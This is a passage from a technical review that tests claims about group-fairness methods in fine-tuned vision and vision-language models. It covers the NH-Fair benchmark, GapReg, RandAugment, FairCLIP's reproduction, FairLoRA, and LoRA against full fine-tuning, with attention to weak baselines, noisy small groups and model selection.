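There is also some evidence that developers can choose well without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues selected their balancing method by the lowest accuracy on any class, which led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, such as climbing and fishing, each tied to a typical place. BAR has no validation set, so they kept the last version of the model. With the larger CLIP, its worst-group accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary last layer. Wang and colleagues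 also list published results for XRM, a method that infers groups for GroupDRO without any group labels, even for validation. It reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, within about five points of the best methods that had group labels.

All these tests use benchmarks with a strong, known shortcut, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for shortcuts. Octadion and colleagues could predict CelebA's gender label from the features almost perfectly, but they warn that inferring groups this way assigns people a sensitive label they never provided, and sometimes the wrong one. They would limit such predictions to cases where the operator already lawfully holds the information, or to internal audits that never affect decisions about individuals.

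## The view that a well-tuned ordinary model does as well

Researchers measure gains in worst-group accuracy against another model, usually one they fine-tuned themselves in the ordinary way. If they tuned their new method for weeks but ran the ordinary model once with default settings, the comparison is weak evidence that the method itself helps. Some researchers now suspect that many published gains come from weak baselines, a lucky choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or chance. They think a developer who carefully tunes an ordinary model will usually do about as well for the worst-off group as one who adds a fairness penalty.

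A weak baseline may explain FairNVT's gain on CelebA's smiling task, since Kamalaruban and colleagues' ordinary model did about as well. Luck in choosing a checkpoint can matter as much. Suppose a validation set has 100 images from the worst-off group, and a developer saves 20 checkpoints whose true accuracy on that group is 80%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so the best of the 20 would score around 87% if their errors were independent. The real boost is smaller because checkpoints from the same run share many errors, but it grows with the number of versions the developer tries. A method with several extra settings to tune therefore has more chances to get a lucky score than a baseline that is run once.

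### How NH-Fair tunes and selects its models

Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark, NH-Fair, to choose settings for ordinary fine-tuning as carefully as for the alternatives. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with 13 other methods on seven datasets. For each method and dataset, they searched 100 to 200 combinations of optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and the method's own settings, and then averaged five runs. The benchmark took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

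All the trained models started from a pretrained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Tan and colleagues also tested CLIP and several large vision-language models but didn't train them further. The comparison of methods therefore doesn't cover fine-tuned vision transformers or LoRA.

Model selection has two stages. The first picks the ordinary model. For each of the two groups, a and b, the researchers note the best accuracy that any ordinary model reached, u_a and u_b. They then choose the model with the smallest distance from that ideal pair:

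distance = √((u_a − acc_a)² + (u_b − acc_b)²)

If the best accuracies for the two groups are 92% and 84%, a model that scores 89% and 83% has a distance of 3.2, and one that scores 91% and 80% has a distance of 4.1. The rule picks the model with 89% and 83%, even if the first group makes up 80% of the images, which gives the other model a higher average accuracy.

The second stage compares each version of a rival method with this baseline. If the baseline is right on 90% of the better-off group and 80% of the worse-off group, a rival can land in one of four zones:

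- Both groups gain, for example to 91% and 83%.
- The worse-off group gains at the other's expense, for example 88% and 83%.
- Both groups lose, for example 87% and 79%.
- The better-off group gains and the worse-off group loses, for example 92% and 78%, so the gap widens.

Tan and colleagues prefer a model that helps both groups, and failing that, one that helps the worse-off group but harms the other. In either case, they choose the model with the smallest accuracy gap between the groups. If every candidate harms both groups, they choose the one closest to the baseline rather than the one with the smallest gap, because a model that guessed at random would have the smallest gap. They make these choices on validation images, then check on test images which groups the chosen models help or harm.

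| Method | What it does | Both gain | One gains at the other's expense | Both lose | Gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Randomly alters training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | Draws together the features of a class across groups | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bias Mimicking | Samples images so that class and group are unrelated | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images from different groups | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
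| LAFTR | Trains features that hide the group from an adversary | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | Balances the groups | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MCDP | Penalises the largest local difference in predictions | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GroupDRO | Trains on the worst group's loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Trains a classifier for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
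| OxonFair (six datasets) | Adjusts predictions after training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg | Penalises the gap in mean predictions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| FIS | Adds the images expected to help accuracy and fairness most | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

RandAugment was the only method that helped both groups on every dataset. GapReg, one of the two fairness penalties tested, did not help both groups on any dataset.

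The table also shows that selection can be unreliable. Only about half of the chosen models fell in the same zone in testing as in validation. DFR appeared to help both groups on all seven datasets in validation but did so on only two in testing. One likely reason is that DFR usually fits its last layer to validation images, so its results on those images overstate its performance.

### GapReg and RandAugment on seven datasets

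The next table gives each method's overall performance, followed by its worst-group performance. The figures are accuracies, except for the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, where they are AUCs. The equalised-odds score is 100 minus the average, over the classes, of the difference between the groups' accuracies within a class, so a higher score is fairer.

| Dataset, task and groups | Ordinary | GapReg | RandAugment | Equalised-odds score: ordinary, GapReg, RandAugment |
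|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: wavy hair, by gender | 86.57, 83.76 | 85.62, 83.17 | 86.72, 83.89 | 81.91, 93.94, 81.73 |
| UTKFace: gender, by race | 92.75, 91.78 | 92.53, 91.70 | 93.19, 92.19 | 97.62, 98.10, 97.62 |
| FairFace: ethnicity, by gender | 66.76, 66.34 | 65.02, 64.12 | 68.37, 67.69 | 96.22, 96.15, 96.14 |
| Facet: visible face, by gender | 67.55, 64.25 | 67.01, 62.22 | 67.83, 64.94 | 96.47, 98.92, 96.68 |
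| HAM10000: malignancy, by age | 88.35, 84.68 | 84.97, 82.57 | 89.09, 84.67 | 88.17, 98.15, 88.43 |
| Fitz17k: malignancy, by skin tone | 89.74, 88.39 | 89.59, 88.52 | 91.29, 90.15 | 94.92, 95.47, 95.61 |
| Waterbirds: bird type, by background | 85.63, 84.20 | 86.45, 85.72 | 86.09, 84.52 | 66.53, 87.48, 68.99 |

GapReg lowered overall performance on six of the seven datasets and improved the worst group's performance on only two, Fitz17k and Waterbirds. Both gains are well within the variation between GapReg runs, which had standard deviations of 2.6 and 4.1 points. The losses on CelebA and FairFace are harder to attribute to chance variation in training, since they are about three to four times the standard error of the difference.

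An ordinary model trained with AdamW also did better than GapReg on both datasets where GapReg helped. Its worst group reached 90.45 on Fitz17k and 86.25 on Waterbirds. This is good evidence that a better baseline can erase a reported gain. However, the main search tried only Adam and SGD, so GapReg might have improved with AdamW too.

GapReg did much better on the measure it targets. On CelebA, it cut the average within-class difference between men and women from 18.1 to 6.1 points, while worst-group accuracy fell from 83.76% to 83.17% and overall accuracy fell by about one point. A developer who mainly wants equal error rates might accept those losses.

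The near-perfect scores on HAM10000 deserve more suspicion. Equalised odds depends on a model's yes-or-no answers, while AUC depends on how it ranks patients. In this dataset 86% of the lesions are benign, and a model that called almost every lesion benign would have an equalised-odds score close to 100 and could still have a respectable AUC. Facet has a similar problem. About two thirds of its images have no visible face, so a model that always answered "no visible face" would score about 67%, nearly as much as the trained models.

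RandAugment rotates and shifts images, among other changes. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes, which could have hidden skin tone. The method needs no group labels and added about 2% to the computing time. It clearly helped only on FairFace and Fitz17k, where the worst group gained 1.4 and 1.8 points. The worst group gained nothing on HAM10000 and less than a point on the other datasets.

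Tan and colleagues say that RandAugment consistently improved parity, but the accuracy gap widened on five of the seven datasets because the better-off group gained more, which is the opposite of levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues also found that RandAugment raised worst-group accuracy, so the benefit has appeared in two separate set-ups. However, augmentation can harm individual classes.

RandAugment ignores groups, so a model trained with it is still an ordinary model. Its success supports the view that better ordinary training comes first. A small follow-up on UTKFace tested whether adding a fairness method to RandAugment improves results further. RandAugment alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.19%, compared with 92.20% when the MCDP penalty was added and 92.17% when GroupDRO was added. Both additions narrowed the accuracy gap from 2.3 points to about 1.6, but the better-off group's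 accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 93.8%. The differences are no larger than the usual spread between runs, but they give no sign that either addition helped the worst group.

### The groups that NH-Fair's Waterbirds figures hide

NH-Fair groups the Waterbirds images by background alone, so the ordinary model's 84.20% is not comparable with published figures for the four combinations of bird and background.

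The equalised-odds score provides some information missing from the two-group figure. A score of 66.53 means that accuracy on the same type of bird differs between backgrounds by 33.5 points on average. The difference is therefore at least 33.5 points for at least one type, so accuracy on at least one of the four combinations of bird type and background is at most 66.5%.

The choice of groups may also hide a benefit of GapReg. GapReg shrank the average difference to 12.5 points while overall accuracy rose slightly, so accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds probably rose by much more than the 1.5 points in the table. NH-Fair doesn't report accuracy for those groups, so this is an inference. The equalised-odds score alone can't confirm it, because accuracy may also have shifted between landbirds and waterbirds.

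### What the statistical tests could detect

Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods do not significantly outperform a well-tuned ordinary model. They base this partly on two tests of ranks. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset, averages the ranks and checks whether the averages differ more than chance would allow. The Nemenyi test then compares the methods in pairs. With k methods and N datasets, it calls two methods different only if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

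CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The constant q depends on the number of methods. OxonFair has no FairFace result, so the test covers the other 13 methods, for which q is about 3.31 at the usual 5% level. With seven datasets, the critical difference is about 6.9 places.

For worst-group performance, the average ranks are 3.3 for RandAugment, 6.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 9.0 for GapReg, which are too close for the test to separate any two of them. Even a method that came first on all seven datasets would have been at most six places ahead of ordinary fine-tuning, and the test would not have separated those two either.

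The tests therefore don't show that the methods are equally good, because seven datasets are too few to decide. The averages are better evidence. If fairness penalties reliably helped the worst group, GapReg should have beaten the ordinary model on more than two datasets.

One unusual run can also make an average misleading. LAFTR's worst-group accuracy on Facet was 4.4 points above the ordinary model's, the largest such gain on any of the six datasets of people. But its standard deviation over five runs was 8.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary model, so one run probably produced most of the gain.

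### FairCLIP on a second attempt

Repeating an experiment can show how much its result depends on the baseline. Luo and colleagues claimed that CLIP favours some groups of patients when used to detect glaucoma, and that ordinary fine-tuning on their medical data reduces the problem. They also claimed that FairCLIP, which penalises differences in similarity scores, further improves both accuracy and fairness. Bakker and colleagues repeated the experiments, running each one three times.

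The results weakly supported the claims about CLIP and ordinary fine-tuning. With a new final layer on CLIP's fixed features, AUC was 80.1% for men and 73.5% for women, and ranged from 73.4% for Black patients to 80.1% for Asian patients. Fine-tuning CLIP before adding the layer raised AUC for women to 76.4% and the lowest AUC for any race to 77.3%. But AUC fell from 75.4% to 67.2% for patients who preferred a language other than English or Spanish. Many of the gains were no larger than the spread between runs.

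The claim about the penalty did not hold up. The next table compares results for the smaller CLIP model, with no new final layer and with race as the attribute.

| Model | Original: overall AUC, worst group | Reproduction: overall AUC, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8%, 66.0% | 70.1%, 68.7% |
| FairCLIP | 70.2%, 69.2% | 66.3%, 64.5% |

In the reproduction, the ranking of FairCLIP and ordinary fine-tuning reversed. The reproduced ordinary model was about as good as the original FairCLIP, so a stronger baseline would have removed nearly all of the original gain. With the larger CLIP model, FairCLIP had a lower AUC than ordinary fine-tuning when trained for race or gender, about the same AUC when trained for ethnicity, and a slightly higher one when trained for language.

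The effects on fairness were erratic. FairCLIP trained for language cut the equalised-odds difference between language groups from 17.4 to 9.3 points, but AUC for Spanish speakers dropped from 62.8% to 50.9%, which is close to guessing. It also had a smaller equalised-odds difference between races (7.0 points) than the version trained for race (14.9 points), which should have done better if the penalty worked as intended.

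Bakker and colleagues also found that the released code selected the best model using the test images, which can make a method look better than it is. They selected models using validation images instead. The code also differed from the published formula: it used a different similarity score and divided each group's scores by their sum before comparing them.

They therefore wrote a version that follows the formula and tuned it for gender. On gender, its AUC was 70.0%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and its equalised-odds difference was 3.4 points, compared with 6.2. Results varied too much between runs to credit the penalty with the fairer result. On race, with the settings chosen for gender, its AUC was only 59.5%, which shows that careless tuning can make a penalty look bad, just as it can a baseline.

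### A gap that closed by two images

Repeated runs average out luck in training, but they don't remove the luck in which images end up in the test set. If a group has n test images and a model's true accuracy on such images is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to adapt Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 8.3 billion parameters that takes images and text, to diagnose glaucoma. They tried a penalty on the accuracy gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, using the average probability of the correct answer as a smooth stand-in for accuracy. They also tried reweighting, which gives rare groups up to ten times their normal weight.

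In their main result, reweighting cut the accuracy gap between ethnic groups from 3.80 to 1.17 percentage points, with overall accuracy at 53.15%. Hispanic patients make up 4.3% of the full dataset, which would suggest about 86 of the 2,000 test images, but the published percentages are consistent with 76.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Hispanic (76 images) | Unknown ethnicity (108 images) | Non-Hispanic (1,816 images) | Gap |
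|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 53.50% | 56.58% (43 right) | 52.78% (57 right) | 53.41% | 3.80 points |
| Reweighting | 53.15% | 53.95% (41 right) | 52.78% (57 right) | 53.14% | 1.17 points |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 53.55% | 57.89% (44 right) | 51.85% (56 right) | 53.47% | 6.04 points |

The gap shrank because the reweighted model classified two fewer Hispanic patients correctly. That group had the highest accuracy under ordinary LoRA, and the group with the lowest did not improve, so this is a very small case of levelling down. With the penalty, the gap widened to 6.04 points because the number of correctly classified images changed by one in each of the two small groups.

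With 76 images and an accuracy of 56.58%, the standard error is 5.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 68%. If a model were equally accurate for all three groups, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 7.3 points in a test set of this make-up, which is larger than every gap in the table. A study would need roughly 1,300 images in each of two groups to distinguish a real difference of 3.8 points from zero.

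Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise, because the images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. But a net change of two images is still almost no evidence that one model is better. Even if the models disagreed on only two Hispanic patients, both changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

The results at other penalty strengths also look like noise. The gap was 2.10 points at λ = 0.1, 6.04 at 0.5 and 2.01 at 1.0. Gu and colleagues suggest that the middle value over-corrected for the minority, but they trained each model only once, and changes of one or two images are enough to explain the pattern.

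The task has two possible answers, and the same model with an untrained classification layer scored 50.15%. An overall accuracy of 53% is therefore close to chance, so small gaps between groups mean little.

### Whether the comparison is fair to penalties

Supporters of penalties can object that NH-Fair evaluates these methods against a goal they were not built for. GapReg and MCDP equalise predictions or error rates, and they had the best average ranks for equalised odds, about 3.0 and 2.6, against 7.5 for the ordinary model. A rule that allows no loss of accuracy for either group will count against a method that gives up some accuracy for equality. The objection is fair if the goal is equal error rates, but much weaker if the goal is to help the worst-off group, because a method should then raise that group's accuracy.

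The selection rule can also affect worst-group results. Tan and colleagues selected some models by overall performance alone as well as by the two-stage rule. GroupDRO beat the ordinary model for the worst group on four of the seven datasets when selected by overall performance, but on only two under the two-stage rule. On HAM10000, its worst-group AUC was 85.23 when selected by overall performance and 83.98 under the two-stage rule, compared with 84.68 for the baseline. Picking the smallest gap on validation images may favour models whose gap is small by luck. There is no such comparison for GapReg, but the two-stage rule could have lowered its worst-group results too.

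The search may also have tried too few weak penalties. It drew GapReg's strength evenly from 0.01 to 5, and less than 2% of that range lies below 0.1. At a strength of 0.01, GapReg is almost identical to ordinary fine-tuning, so a search that covered weak penalties well and always picked the best setting would rarely do worse than the baseline. Some of GapReg's losses to the baseline may therefore be due to how the researchers tuned it.

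Another reply is that tuning a baseline for fairness is itself a fairness intervention. NH-Fair's ordinary model ignores groups during training, but the researchers need group labels on the validation images to choose it, so in principle the benchmark compares two ways of using group information.

This choice made little difference. When Tan and colleagues selected the ordinary model by overall performance instead, worst-group performance changed by 0.1 points or less on six datasets and fell by about one point on HAM10000. The ordinary model did well mostly because of the general search over training settings, which any developer can run without group labels. That search takes 100 or more training runs, whereas GapReg adds less than 1% to the time of a single run. But GapReg went through a search of the same size and still lost worst-group accuracy on five datasets.

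## How much depends on the pretrained model and on how it is tuned

Tan and colleagues tested fairness methods on only one pretrained network, and without LoRA. Sukumaran and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, DINO and ViT both fully and with LoRA, and ran each combination with and without FairLoRA's penalty on the variance of the class losses. On Waterbirds, the choice of pretrained model and tuning method mattered far more than the penalty.

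### FairLoRA's results on GeoDE and Waterbirds

Each figure below is an average over three runs, followed by the standard deviation where shown. Each arrow points from the result without the penalty to the result with it. The lowest F1 is the F1 score of the worst class, multiplied by 100. GeoDE has 40 classes and Waterbirds has two.

| GeoDE | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest F1 of any class |
|---|---|---|
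| CLIP, LoRA | 97.35 → 97.58 | 87.24 ± 0.25 → 88.93 ± 0.48 |
| CLIP, full | 97.49 → 97.57 | 88.26 ± 1.12 → 88.12 ± 0.42 |
| DINO, LoRA | 94.38 → 94.53 | 86.96 ± 0.91 → 87.65 ± 0.83 |
| DINO, full | 91.05 → 91.63 | 83.08 ± 0.48 → 83.96 ± 1.00 |
| ViT, LoRA | 94.29 → 94.71 | 86.76 ± 0.77 → 87.09 ± 1.45 |
| ViT, full | 94.39 → 94.89 | 87.03 ± 0.32 → 87.44 ± 0.73 |

| Waterbirds | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest F1 of either class |
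|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 93.83 → 93.87 | 72.74 ± 2.94 → 73.45 ± 1.96 |
| CLIP, full | 92.27 → 92.24 | 67.37 ± 5.80 → 67.23 ± 5.36 |
| DINO, LoRA | 89.27 → 89.21 | 77.13 ± 2.00 → 77.01 ± 1.93 |
| DINO, full | 83.07 → 82.90 | 64.94 ± 2.91 → 64.36 ± 1.85 |
| ViT, LoRA | 91.83 → 90.91 | 82.05 ± 0.21 → 80.50 ± 2.23 |
| ViT, full | 90.02 → 88.96 | 77.93 ± 1.48 → 76.05 ± 0.87 |

On GeoDE, the penalty raised average accuracy in all six pairings and the lowest F1 in five. On Waterbirds, it raised both measures for CLIP with LoRA and neither in the other five pairings. The two measures moved in the same direction in 11 of the 12 pairings, so there is little sign of a trade-off between the average and the worst class. On Waterbirds, this agreement is partly arithmetic, because with only two classes the two F1 scores determine the accuracy.

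Only two of the twelve changes in the lowest F1 exceed the variation between runs, taken as the larger of the two standard deviations beside each change. These are the gain for CLIP with LoRA on GeoDE and the loss for fully fine-tuned ViT on Waterbirds.

The CLIP accuracies on Waterbirds look wrong. F1 scores of 72.74 and 92.02 imply an accuracy of about 87.7%, six points below the 93.83% in the table, and the other three CLIP rows are off by six to eight points. The DINO and ViT accuracies are consistent with their F1 scores. CLIP therefore probably did worse than ViT on Waterbirds, although it ranks first in the table. Its three-point lead on GeoDE may also be unreliable, since its lowest F1 with LoRA is barely above DINO's.

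Sukumaran and colleagues suspected that disparities grow when the new images differ a lot from the pretraining images. They measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections as another network encodes them. The distance from ImageNet was 54 for GeoDE, 118 for Waterbirds and 182 for Aircraft, a dataset of 100 types of aeroplane. This distance does not explain when the penalty helps. The penalty raised the lowest F1 in five of six pairings on both GeoDE and Aircraft, but in only one of six on Waterbirds, whose distance is between theirs.

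### What the Waterbirds figures imply for the worst group

The lowest F1 in these tables is a minimum over classes, so it can hide the failure that Waterbirds was built to expose. Accuracy on waterbirds on land can still be worked out from two other published figures, the recall for waterbirds and the difference in that recall between the two backgrounds. If the images contain equal numbers of waterbirds on land and on water, then

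accuracy on land = recall − difference / 2

For CLIP with LoRA and no penalty, this gives 74.06 − 43.86/2 = 52.1%.

The validation and test sets each have equal numbers of waterbirds on the two backgrounds, but the published figures appear to come from the validation set. That set has 133 waterbirds on each background, and all 12 recalls match a whole number of correct answers summed over three runs on those 266 birds. The 12 differences between backgrounds match in the same way.

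| Accuracy on waterbirds on land | LoRA: without, with penalty | Full: without, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.1%, 57.4% | 48.4%, 47.6% |
| DINO | 65.7%, 65.4% | 44.1%, 43.4% |
| ViT | 70.2%, 71.2% | 60.7%, 59.4% |

The accuracy in every row is the lowest of the four combinations of bird and background. The penalty's largest gain was 5.3 points, for CLIP with LoRA. That is seven more birds classified correctly out of 133 in an average run, which is promising but could partly reflect which birds are in the set. The other five changes were no larger than 1.3 points. With full fine-tuning, the penalty slightly lowered worst-group accuracy for all three models.

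Some pairs of results are almost identical with and without the penalty. Over three runs, DINO with LoRA classified 650 waterbirds correctly without the penalty and 649 with it. For fully fine-tuned CLIP, the totals were 572 and 571. Either the search selected a very weak penalty, or the training losses were already too small for the penalty to have much effect.

Model selection may also have inflated the results. Sukumaran and colleagues say they chose models by "best evaluation accuracy", and the Waterbirds results appear to come from validation images, so the same images were probably used both to choose models and to report results. On GeoDE they used 80% of the images for training and 20% for evaluation, and they describe no third set. They also tried five penalty strengths, which gave the penalised models more chances of a high accuracy score by luck. This matters on GeoDE because most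 of the gains there were under half a point.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning raised DINO's lowest F1 on Waterbirds by 12 points and its accuracy on waterbirds on land by 22 points. The fairness penalty changed each by less than one point. LoRA also raised the lowest F1 on Waterbirds for ViT and CLIP by four to five points.

A likely reason is that Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images. Full fine-tuning can change all 86 million weights to fit them, and may replace useful pretrained features with ones that respond to the background. LoRA at rank 8 trains only about 326,000 values, which limits how much it can change those features. Sukumaran and colleagues also measured how much background information leaks into each model by how accurately it identifies land or water. Without the penalty, this accuracy was lower under LoRA for all three models,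 for example 60.1% against 66.2% for DINO. Mao and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since training a single block avoided much of the overfitting they saw when training the whole network.

Poor tuning could explain part of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning for DINO. Full fine-tuning reached 83.1% accuracy, and a classifier that labeled every bird in the validation set a landbird would reach 77.8%. LoRA's lead over such a weak baseline may be little evidence of how well LoRA works in general.

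LoRA's advantage disappears on Aircraft, where the classes look very similar and a model may need to change its features more to separate them. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy than LoRA for ViT (74.2% against 70.1%) and DINO (71.3% against 69.4%), and CLIP's accuracy was about the same with both. Full fine-tuning also gave ViT a higher lowest per-class F1 (32.2 against 26.0). The penalty raised CLIP's average accuracy by about five points with either method. With LoRA, it also raised CLIP's lowest per-class F1 from 17.6 to 27.4, but the 27.4 has a standard deviation of 15.3 because a minimum over 100 classes is very noisy.

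Pruning, which removes weights from a network, can harm small groups most because the network has less capacity left for unusual examples. LoRA also limits capacity, so it might be less fair for the same reason. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* by fine-tuning a ViT-Base and a larger transformer, Swin-v2-Large, to predict gender and age from the face photographs in UTKFace, with race as the group. They ran each experiment five times.

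On ViT-Base, LoRA looked somewhat less fair than full fine-tuning, with lower accuracy on Black faces when predicting age and a larger equalised-odds difference when predicting gender. Both disadvantages disappeared with Swin-v2-Large on the same tasks and data. The choice of measure also mattered, since the two methods looked equally fair on gender by demographic parity. Ding and colleagues again found no consistent pattern of LoRA being less fair when they tested language models. They add that this does not prove fairness, and that they did not test combinations of attributes.

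These results are consistent with the ones on Waterbirds. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, LoRA could match full fine-tuning in overall performance, so they compared the groups between models of similar quality. On Waterbirds, the fully fine-tuned DINO model's average accuracy was six points lower, and its worst-group accuracy was lower too. UTKFace also has no shortcut comparable to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so LoRA could help less by preserving the pretrained features.

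### How much the rank matters

Sukumaran and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly in many experiments at ranks below 4 but held up from rank 8 onwards. Between ranks 8 and 128, neither accuracy nor fairness rose steadily, although a higher rank should help the worst-off group if limited capacity were the main problem. The best rank depended on the model and the dataset. On GeoDE, CLIP reached good results at lower ranks than the other two models. Results varied less from rank to rank with the fairness penalty than without it.

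Ding and colleagues tested much higher ranks, up to 768 on ViT-Base, and found no clear effect of rank on accuracy or equalised odds. A rank-768 correction can represent any change to a 768 by 768 matrix. However, LoRA is usually applied to only some of the matrices in each layer, so much of the network stays frozen even at this rank.

Language models may behave differently from vision models. According to Sukumaran and colleagues, *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that LoRA's fairness approaches that of full fine-tuning as the rank rises. They did not see this pattern in their vision models, where low ranks were usually good enough.

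*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) shows how easily such a pattern can arise by chance. In single runs, LoRA appeared to match full fine-tuning only in larger models, but this dependence on model size disappeared with three runs of each version. Ranks 4 and 64 performed alike, and only rank 2 was clearly worse. Full fine-tuning gave about the same average precision as LoRA, but its results varied roughly twice as much from run to run. This study concerns overall performance, but the lowest F1 scores on Waterbirds also varied more under full fine-tuning for all three of FairLoRA's models.

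### Pretraining data, pretraining method and features

FairLoRA's results cannot separate the effect of CLIP's pretraining data from that of its training objective. This CLIP model also uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while DINO and ViT use 16 by 16, so it divides a standard 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 patches instead of 196. The larger patches could make small details of a bird harder to pick out.

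*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) removes one of these differences by training CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same images. The two models did about equally well on robustness tests, but CLIP was clearly better at fine distinctions, such as those between car models. This suggests that CLIP's reputation for robustness comes more from its data than from its captions. Robustness to new kinds of images is broader than worst-group accuracy, though, and a model can be robust in this sense and still rely on backgrounds.

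Results from newer models don't answer the question either. *DINOv3* reports 89.8% accuracy at recognising the plant and animal species in iNaturalist 2021, compared with 87.0% for the best model trained with text, but accuracy on a rare group could be much lower than this average. The choice of model can matter for such groups. When Octadion and colleagues fitted an ordinary last layer to fixed features, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on the pretrained model and the dataset.

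A ranking of pretrained models may depend on how the developer prepares their features, even when the features themselves are fixed. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tests whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated and equally variable before the developer fits a last layer. With DINO features, whitening improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it did no better than putting each feature on the same scale. If a comparison of pretrained models skips this scaling, one model could appear better only because of the scale of its features.

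### Larger models and class balance

Model size may also matter. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ConvNeXt-V2 networks in six sizes, from 3.4 to 87.7 million weights. They repeated the experiment with ResNets and Swin transformers, and with text models of up to about 100 million weights. Average accuracy rose with size however they balanced the classes, but worst-group accuracy did not.

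Worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size when a suitable balancing method was used, by up to 12 points among models large enough to fit all their training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models did no better for the worst group and sometimes did worse. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the larger ConvNeXt models kept improving well past the size at which they classified every training image correctly. Veldanda and colleagues found that a penalty stops working at that point, so balancing seems to affect large networks in a way that a penalty on training losses does not.

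Discarding images helped on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, so the suitable choice depends on the dataset. The benefit of model size also varied between network families. On Waterbirds, ResNets improved more with size when they were trained with balancing than without it. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not make larger ResNets better than smaller ones.

Earlier work without class balancing reached more pessimistic conclusions about large pretrained models, and LaBonte and colleagues show that those conclusions depended on the training recipe. However, their largest image model is about the size of a ViT-Base, while DINOv3 has 7 billion weights, so assuming that the trend continues that far would be a long extrapolation.

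### Bias inherited from pretraining

A pretrained model can also carry associations that the developer never sees. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) created an extreme case by training a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 1,024 images to recognise other attributes, such as earrings. For comparison, they fine-tuned three networks, each first trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

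The network trained on gender ended up no more biased than the comparison networks for seven of the 11 attributes, but more biased for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags). Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. It also faded as the number of fine-tuning images grew. The choice of pretrained network stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags.

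Wang and Russakovsky then asked whether a different mix of fine-tuning images could remove the bias. They started from MoCo, a model pretrained without labels, and fine-tuned it on 1,024 images in which women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The test images had the same proportion throughout.

| Share of women among people with eyebags | AUC | Men's false positive rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|
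| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

A modest change in the mix of fine-tuning images removed about 40% of the bias with no visible loss of performance, and a larger change removed most of it but lowered AUC by three points. Both required new images. Reweighting the existing images helped less, cutting the difference from 45 to 34 points at the 30% mix and to 17 at the 40% mix. This is good news for the developer because a thousand fine-tuning images are far easier to change than millions of pretraining images.

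The same approach worked in about half the cases when the pretraining data had no examples of one version of an object. Wang and Russakovsky simulated this with pairs of attributes, such as blond and brown hair as two kinds of "light hair". With 128 fine-tuning images, raising the kind missing from pretraining from 10% to 30% of the positive images made up for the gap in six of 12 pairs. With 1,024 images, it did so in eight.

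Another experiment used household objects from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at different income levels. Of the 128 fine-tuning images, 10% came from Dollar Street and the rest from a less diverse collection. A network pretrained on GeoDE was right on 13.1% of the Dollar Street test images, compared with 8.4% for one pretrained on ImageNet. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20% raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%, well above the GeoDE network's 13.1%. These results are weak evidence for real applications, because all three accuracies are lower than random guessing among the task's 15 objects would give. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five, so such guesses would be right a third of the time.

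These experiments trained every layer, and that may be essential. Wang and Russakovsky note that earlier work found bias persisting even after fine-tuning on unbiased data, and they attribute the difference to the frozen layers in that work. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights but can still change what each layer computes, so bias might or might not persist with it. LoRA tends to stay close to the pretrained features, which seemed to help on Waterbirds but would be a disadvantage if those features carried the bias.

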